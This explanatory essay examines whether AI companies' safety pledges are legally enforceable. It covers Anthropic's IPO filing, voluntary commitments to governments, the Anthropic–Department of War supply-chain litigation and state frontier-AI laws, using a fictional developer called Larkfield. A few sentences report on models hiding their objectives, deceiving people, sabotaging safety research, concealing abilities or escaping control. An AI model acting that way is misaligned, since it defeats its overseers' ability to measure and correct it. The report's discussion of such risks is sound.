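OpenAI has not yet gone public. It submitted confidential IPO paperwork in June, ABC News reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). But by December Altman no longer aimed to list the company in 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. Rule 10b-5 already covers what OpenAI tells buyers of its privately sold shares.

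In its S-1, Anthropic treats its leaders' public statements as a business risk. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, says the company told investors that its executives' positions, values and statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators. The possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect staff. The warning is less hypothetical than most because of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over military uses of its models.

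Anthropic warned that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also warned that it could be harmed both by the positions it takes on political, social and environmental issues and by failing to take one. An investor who bought shares after reading these warnings would have little basis for complaint if Amodei's next essay antagonized the White House.

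Anthropic was careful not to guarantee that its safety measures would work. It told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan reported that Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as they get better at hiding their objectives.

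Investors also have notice that Anthropic's main safety policy can change, because the company publishes its revisions. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and its changelog lists earlier versions. Anyone who bought shares in November believing the rules were permanent would have ignored that history.

Thezvi thought Anthropic had used its S-1 to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to look as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the S-1 gives investors less to rely on than Amodei's essays do. A lawyer for disappointed shareholders could compare the two, but Anthropic's lawyers would reply that it had written the more cautious document for investors.

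### The promise on the first day of trading

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He also said it would not give in to business or political pressure, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

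Investors who bought in the offering at $83 committed their money before Amodei published his message, so they could not have relied on it for that purchase. The message also came too late to be part of the registration statement, which rules out a Section 11 claim unless Anthropic had made the same promise there. Those who bought on the Nasdaq from 19 November, the day he published it, could try a claim under Rule 10b-5, but they would have to show that he did not mean what he wrote. "Confidence" is also a judgement, so *Omnicare* would protect him if his confidence was honest and had a reasonable basis. Anthropic might also claim the safe harbour, but investors could answer that it excludes statements connected with an IPO, including a message celebrating one.

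Later statements could carry more legal risk than the promise. If Anthropic launched a model next spring and told investors it was confident the model was safe, while its executives expressed serious doubts in internal messages, investors could sue over that statement without having to prove what Amodei intended in November.

Anthropic would point to its risk factors. Suppose Larkfield's prospectus includes this passage: "We have said that we will pause training if our safeguards fail. We may change this policy or fail to follow it, which could harm our reputation and our business." The first sentence confirms that Larkfield made the promise, and the whole passage is evidence that Larkfield thought breaking it could matter to investors. But the second sentence makes it harder for investors to argue that they relied on the promise. If Larkfield drops the policy a year later and its shares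 fall, it can reply that it warned investors this could happen.

The warning protects Larkfield only while it is true. If Larkfield had already ignored two safeguard failures when it wrote that it "may" fail to follow the policy, the warning would be misleading because it described past failures as a possibility. Facebook's investors made this argument about the company's warnings that outsiders might misuse its users' data, saying Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question. Anthropic avoided this problem, at least regarding its executives' statements, by telling investors that the criticism had already begun.

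### Why investors cannot enforce the promise

Even if shareholders proved that Larkfield's chief executive never intended to pause training, a court would award them only money and would not order the company to stop training. The court would estimate how much the false promise had inflated the price they paid for their shares, and Larkfield or its insurers would pay them the difference. The SEC has wider powers, but it normally uses them to correct what companies tell investors. Even the unusual restriction on Musk dealt with who must approve his posts and didn't cover how Tesla builds cars.

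Shareholders also have no claim when a broken promise raises the share price. If Larkfield skips its pause, launches three months ahead of a rival and watches its shares rise, its investors have lost nothing. The people most worried about the skipped pause may own no shares, and they have no claim whether the price rises or falls. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the related complaint that Anthropic's prospectus covers the risks to shareholders at length but has little on the risks to everyone else. He argues that AI companies should have to produce a second prospectus for the public.

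Shareholders who dislike how Anthropic treats its safety promises cannot vote its leaders out. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In Thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Because this structure also protects the founders from shareholders who want models launched sooner, Amodei has the power to keep his promise on pacing, but ordinary shareholders cannot force him to.

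The listing opened one route outside securities law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware lets stockholders sue if the directors neglect their duty to balance profit against other interests. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need to hold only $2 million worth of shares between them, or 2% of the company if that is less. At the offer price, $2 million was about 24,000 Anthropic shares. The shareholders could ask a judge to order the directors to do their duty, and might cite a broken safety promise as evidence that the directors had not. But the law protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. A board that had discussed the promise before dropping it would probably meet that standard.

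## How much force does a pledge to a government have?

A pledge to a government usually has no legal force of its own. Officials can rarely sue over it, because the company received nothing in exchange, and they cannot fine the company unless a statute lets them. But governments can hold up a merger, pass a law, prosecute someone who lies to them or stop buying a company's products, and a pledge has more force when tied to one of these powers.

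### Three pledges compared

Seven AI companies announced the first major pledge at the White House in July 2023, under President Biden. Sixteen companies, including Chinese, South Korean and Emirati developers, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. More companies later joined both pledges. The White House Accord followed in September 2026.

| | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
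| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main verbs | "Commit to" | "Will" and "commit not to" | "Believe" and "should", with one "will" |
| Scope | Mostly models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023 | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Frontier models, during training and deployment |
| Deadline | None | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| Monitoring | Companies report publicly on their own models | Companies report publicly and share more with governments "as appropriate" | An outside auditor or evaluator reports to a committee of the company's board |
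| Penalty | None | None | None |

The 2023 text has eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and marking AI-generated audio and images as such. The language is mostly firm, but the scope is narrow. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models of the time. A company could therefore have released another model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it and without breaking the commitment.

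The Seoul text is the most demanding. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. After February 2025, anyone could check whether a company had published its framework. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could set them high enough to keep the promise without ever holding back a model.

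The Accord's signatories write that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits: internal controls over what models can do, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government negotiator points out that "believe" and "should" make the sentence unfalsifiable. If Meta had no outside auditor a year later, Mark Zuckerberg could still truthfully say he believed it should have one. The negotiator found the word "will" only at the end, where the companies write that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", a promise that a few meetings a year would mostly satisfy.

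The negotiator's reading may be slightly too harsh. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories also committed their companies to adopting the framework whether or not it becomes law, so a company that never appointed an auditor would be breaking that commitment. But the commitment has no date, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, who observed that the Accord also leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. A company could hire a friendly consultancy for a week and claim to have complied.

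The Accord also lacks Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### What an enforceable agreement looks like

The negotiator used to work for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. When CFIUS finds a risk that the parties could reduce, it can require them to sign an agreement before it lets the deal go ahead. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the law requires such an agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Government lawyers would replace "believe" and "should" with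 "will" or "shall".

These agreements often require the company to appoint a security officer and pay for an independent monitor, both of whom the government can reject. A breach can cost millions of dollars, and sometimes as much as the value of the deal. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching a 2018 agreement tied to its merger with Sprint. The committee found that T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and had not reported all the incidents promptly.

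A CFIUS lawyer rewriting the Accord's third layer for Larkfield AI, the fictional developer, might write, "Larkfield shall, within 60 days, engage an auditor to whom the Department of Commerce does not object. The auditor shall have access to all safety test results and shall report to Larkfield and the Department every quarter." An official could tell on day 61 whether Larkfield had complied. The auditor would also have a reason to be frank, because its reports would go to the government as well as to its client.

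But better drafting would not have been enough. Companies accept strict terms from CFIUS because the government can block or unwind their deal if they refuse. The six companies that signed the Accord did not need President Trump's approval for a deal that day, and as the negotiator points out, nothing in the document changes their commercial incentive to keep testing the limits of what AI can do. They may still have wanted something from him. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, summed up the Accord's first point as "We agree not to be regulated", in a comment quoted in Nautilus. Any such exchange would have been political, and no court would enforce it.

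### The case for voluntary pledges

Supporters of pledges can point out that the realistic alternative in 2026 was often no federal rule. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse and the Accord as a stopgap. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. The companies, by contrast, could agree on a page of text in time for a single meeting and revise it the next year if it emphasised the wrong risks. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

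Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A standard could also eventually acquire legal force through negligence cases. If most developers hire outside auditors, a court might treat an audit as ordinary care and ask why the defendant had gone without one.

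Pledges can also prepare the way for legislation. The White House fact sheet on the 2023 pledge, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, presented it as a step to be followed by an executive order and bipartisan legislation. That October, President Biden issued the order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Congress never passed a matching law, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The voluntary pledge therefore remained after the binding order ended, since the companies had said they intended to keep it until regulation covered the same issues, though researchers who scored the companies found that they kept it unevenly.

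There is less reason to see the Accord as groundwork for law. Its signatories write only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Trump opposes federal AI legislation. He called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

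The government's next steps may help show which side is right. In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy on AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. If the report recommended turning the four layers into law, the Accord would look more like the first draft of a statute. If the report left them out, Marcus's interpretation would be more convincing.

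### Did the companies promise Britain early access?

Sometimes it is unclear whether a company made a pledge at all. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told a London technology conference that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give the UK "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". That November, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release. Many people took this to mean that the companies would give their unreleased models to the UK's new AI Safety Institute.

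In April 2024, Politico reported that the institute had been unable to test most of the leading new models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta dealt mainly with the equivalent American institute. Neither man spoke as if his company already owed Britain access. Their remarks fit a much narrower agreement, under which companies would work with governments on testing but decide which models to share, when and with whom.

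The public record favours the narrower version. The announcements were in Sunak's words, and he had a political interest in making the deal sound substantial. The UK published the Bletchley outcome as a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of a discussion, not a document each company signs. Even the June wording was loose, because a company could provide "priority" access to a model already on sale. However, a company can correct a prime minister who credits it with a promise, and if it stays silent and enjoys the good publicity, it is partly responsible for what the public believes. A court would probably find no contract, but the companies' reputations suffered anyway.

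Some of the access came later, when Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing it in June 2024. That August, the American institute announced that it had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covering access to major new models before and after release. With a signed agreement, neither side has to rely on a politician's description of what the other promised.

Outsiders still need to see the text of a pledge. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported on the framework that emerged from a White House meeting with the main developers in August. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations was still asking Trump to publish it, and objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH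 AI Framework* (2026) to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. If a developer broke its promises under the framework, the officials who had read it could complain, but the public could not, nor could a smaller competitor that wanted to know whether it was getting the same treatment.

### Breaking a promise and telling a lie

A company that sincerely makes a pledge to a government and later breaks it has usually committed no crime, but lying to the government can be a crime. Under Section 1001 of the US criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years, even if they were not under oath.

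Suppose Larkfield's chief executive writes to the Department of Commerce, "An outside laboratory tests every model before we release it." If she knows this is false, she risks prosecution. Suppose she instead writes, "We will hire an outside laboratory next year", and the company then spends the money on computing power. She has probably committed no crime, unless prosecutors can prove she never intended to hire one. In *United States v. Shah* (1995), a federal appeals court held that a promise to the government can be a false statement if the speaker does not mean to keep it. The defendant had bid for a government contract and promised not to reveal his prices to competitors. Prosecutors rarely have evidence of intent as clear as they had in *Shah*, and a company's plans can change for many innocent reasons.

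Testimony to Congress follows similar rules. Section 1001 applies to investigations and reviews by congressional committees, and a witness under oath can also be charged with perjury for making a material statement he does not believe. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee, under oath, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. The statement about training was a claim of present fact, so it could have been perjury if it was false. The statement about plans, if sincere, would have stayed true even if OpenAI had later changed its plans and started training in August.

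A careful witness can mislead a committee without committing perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the answer did not match the question and pressed him further. A senator who asks whether a company tests all its models, and is told that it "takes testing extremely seriously", should therefore ask again.

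A plan described in testimony does not become a contract, even if it is precise and sincere. The committee has offered nothing in exchange, and a senator has no authority to make contracts for the United States. The committee can call the witness back to explain why the plan changed, and it can propose a law.

In Britain, witnesses before parliamentary committees seldom take an oath. Deliberately misleading a committee is a contempt of Parliament, but the House of Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. The European Union's AI Act has a more practical sanction: the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

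### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute over military uses of Claude showed that a company's stance can have serious consequences even if the company has made no promise. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, and was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified government networks. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy specific to government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

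The contract, the usage policy and Dario Amodei's public position have different legal effects. Anthropic and the department could each hold the other to the contract. The usage policy sets out what customers may do with Claude. It binds a customer that has accepted it as part of the deal, and it mainly restricts the customer rather than Anthropic. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, that democracies should treat the use of AI for mass surveillance of their own people as a red line, but his public position bound nobody.

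Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain. Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using its technology. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

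Anthropic won its case in California. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin held that a company enforcing its contract's limits in good faith did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government.

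On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas thought it reasonable for officials to worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when they needed it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

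The two courts disagreed most directly about free speech. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that its protected speech caused the government to act against it. The D.C. Circuit found no such link. It noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety, and concluded that the company lost that business because it refused a contract term. That is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the department, but it does not fully explain why officials labelled the company a security risk instead of only ending the contract. The majority accepted Hegseth's view that a "clean break" was better than a slow review of every system that used Claude, and reasoned that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much.

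Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop hidden sabotage and that the majority had stretched it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lawyers writing in National Law Review similarly warned that, under the majority's reasoning, the government could designate an ordinary software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

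Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions important enough for the full court. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. No later decision has been reported.

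Amodei's public position was never a commitment, but it had legal consequences under either court's account. In California, Anthropic built a successful claim on it as protected speech. In Washington, the judges examined the company's record of advocacy to decide why the government had acted. The position also affects what Anthropic has to tell investors. Nolan reported that the company's share prospectus warned of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the litigation ends, and said that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

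The restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude did the company more harm in the D.C. Circuit than anything Amodei had written. Katsas stressed that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". That would normally reassure a customer worried about misuse, but under the majority's reading it can make a supplier a security risk. A company that publicly promises that its model will refuse certain military tasks, and trains the model accordingly, may then face the choice Henderson described, to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

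## When does the law require a company to follow its own published policy?

A company can normally change or ignore its own published policy without breaking any law. But since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws penalize companies for breaking their commitments, while the pledges to governments carried no penalty. The company still writes most of the policy, though, and can rewrite it later.

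### How California's SB 53 works

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

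A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier safety framework. The words "comply with" make the company's own policy legally binding. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and risks from using its models internally. But the legislature did not set thresholds or decide which safeguards are good enough. A company could perhaps meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

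The duty also covers only catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. SB 53 therefore usually doesn't cover promises about children's safety or electricity prices.

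Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from earlier sections, is large enough to be covered and writes its 21 days of outside testing into its framework. If it launches a model on day 12, it breaks the law as well as its own policy. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

Larkfield can still shorten the 21 days to 7, because the new rule doesn't have to be as strict as the old one. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the wording seems to let a company change its framework and tell the public up to 30 days later. Larkfield might claim it adopted the 7-day rule the night before the launch. The Attorney General could answer that the published version applied until Larkfield replaced it, and the text is unclear on this point.

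An analysis prepared for the California Legislature shows that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. The total could be higher if a court counted each model or each day as a separate violation, but the statute has no rule for counting violations.

The Attorney General also has to learn of a violation. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report one to him, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who knows that testers had only 12 days could therefore be the state's best source of evidence.

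### Does the ban on false statements cover an interview?

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

The text does not limit either ban to official documents or advertising, so a chief executive's interview or essay can break the law if she is speaking for the company. That will usually be easy to show for an interview about the company's safety practices, but it may be harder for an essay on a personal website that discusses both her own beliefs and the company's conduct. The penalty falls on the company, not on her.

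Under SB 53, the state does not have to show that the statement reached a customer or an investor, or that anyone lost money. In this respect the law covers more than consumer or securities law does. But it covers only some of what a CEO might say, as these remarks by Larkfield's CEO show.

| Remark in an interview | Does the ban apply? |
| --- | --- |
| "Outside testers had 21 days with our last model to look for catastrophic risks," when they had 12 | Probably, because this is a false claim about how Larkfield manages those risks |
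| "We have followed our framework to the letter," when staff skipped a required test | Probably, if the test was important |
| "We will pause training if our safeguards fail" | Not if she means it, even if Larkfield later carries on |
| "Nobody takes safety more seriously than we do" | Probably not, because the claim is too vague to be materially false |
| "AI could go badly wrong for humanity" | No, because this is an opinion about AI in general |

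The promise to pause would become enforceable if Larkfield put it in its framework. Otherwise SB 53 requires only that the chief executive tell the truth about it.

A false statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If the head of testing had told the chief executive that the testers got 21 days, her mistake in repeating it would probably be exempt. If she had guessed, she might have been honest but unreasonable, which would not be enough. Investors suing over the same remark under Rule 10b-5 would have to show that she knew it was false or was reckless, so California's standard is stricter on careless speakers.

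The First Amendment could narrow the ban. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the government could not make it a crime merely to lie about having won a military medal. A company could cite that case to defend a non-advertising essay about AI policy. Its argument would be weaker for a false compliance report, which is much more closely tied to the state's regulation of the company.

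### The allegation against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said this was the first model it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The label comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework.

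The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

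OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

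Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements, not failures to follow a published framework, so OpenAI could break the law even if it honestly misread its own rule. But the state would have to prove that the rule required the safeguards, which is harder when the wording is ambiguous. Judges often interpret unclear contract wording against the party that wrote it. They might do the same here, since otherwise a company could protect itself by writing vague rules.

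If the system card's note about autonomy materially changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI had no further duty if the note only explained what the framework already meant.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. Bonta has not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

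In September, Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and he later subpoenaed the company about other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Associated Press and Los Angeles Times reports on his November lawsuit for public nuisance and unfair competition do not mention SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty when a developer violates its own framework, but it leaves the state free to use stronger remedies under other laws.

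### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, including the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

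The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. If companies publish vague frameworks, the office may be able to demand more information without a new law.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

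| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies must follow their frameworks from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Required check by outsiders | None | None | Annual audit |

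The law firm Akerman says California and New York still lack a clear way to verify that a company is following its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise treats independent verification as the main advance in the Illinois law.

The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describing and explaining any material departures. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as it would for an audit of its financial accounts, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

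An audit of this kind would have been useful in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal test results would have had to decide whether the framework required the missing safeguards, whereas the Midas Project had to work from what OpenAI had published.

### What signing the EU code changes

In the European Union, a company's main duties come from the AI Act rather than its own policy. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category that covers the most capable models, to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

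The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories to the safety and security chapter promise to write a safety framework, put it into practice and share it with the Commission's AI Office.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company a recognised way to show that it is complying with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

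To fine a signatory, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act, for instance by failing to reduce a serious risk, or had obstructed an inquiry. Breaking the code is not enough by itself, though it could be strong evidence that the company broke the Act. A company that follows the code may still have failed to meet its duties, but the Commission must take commitments made in the code into account when it sets a fine. The code therefore gives a company's framework some indirect legal force, but it does not make a chief executive's statements in an interview binding.

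### Why keep two documents?

Once a company can be fined for breaking its policy, it has a reason to separate the commitments it is prepared to defend in court from the rest. Anthropic has done this by keeping its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When it published the framework, it said the RSP would continue to reflect its own view of best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it.

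There are legitimate reasons for this arrangement. The RSP can include experiments that may not work, or cover risks outside the legal definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic has also revised it several times, and if the whole document were its legal framework, the company would have to publish a justification for every material change. A regulator may also prefer a stable document about procedures that an inspector can check.

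The arrangement also lowers Anthropic's legal risk. If Larkfield moved its 21 days of testing into a voluntary policy and promised only "appropriate" testing in its legal framework, it could launch on day 12 with little risk of a penalty. Thezvi's complaint that Anthropic wrote one document for the law and another "for real" applies most strongly to promises like this, where the specific commitment appears only in the voluntary policy and the legal framework is vague. It applies less to commitments that appear in both documents.

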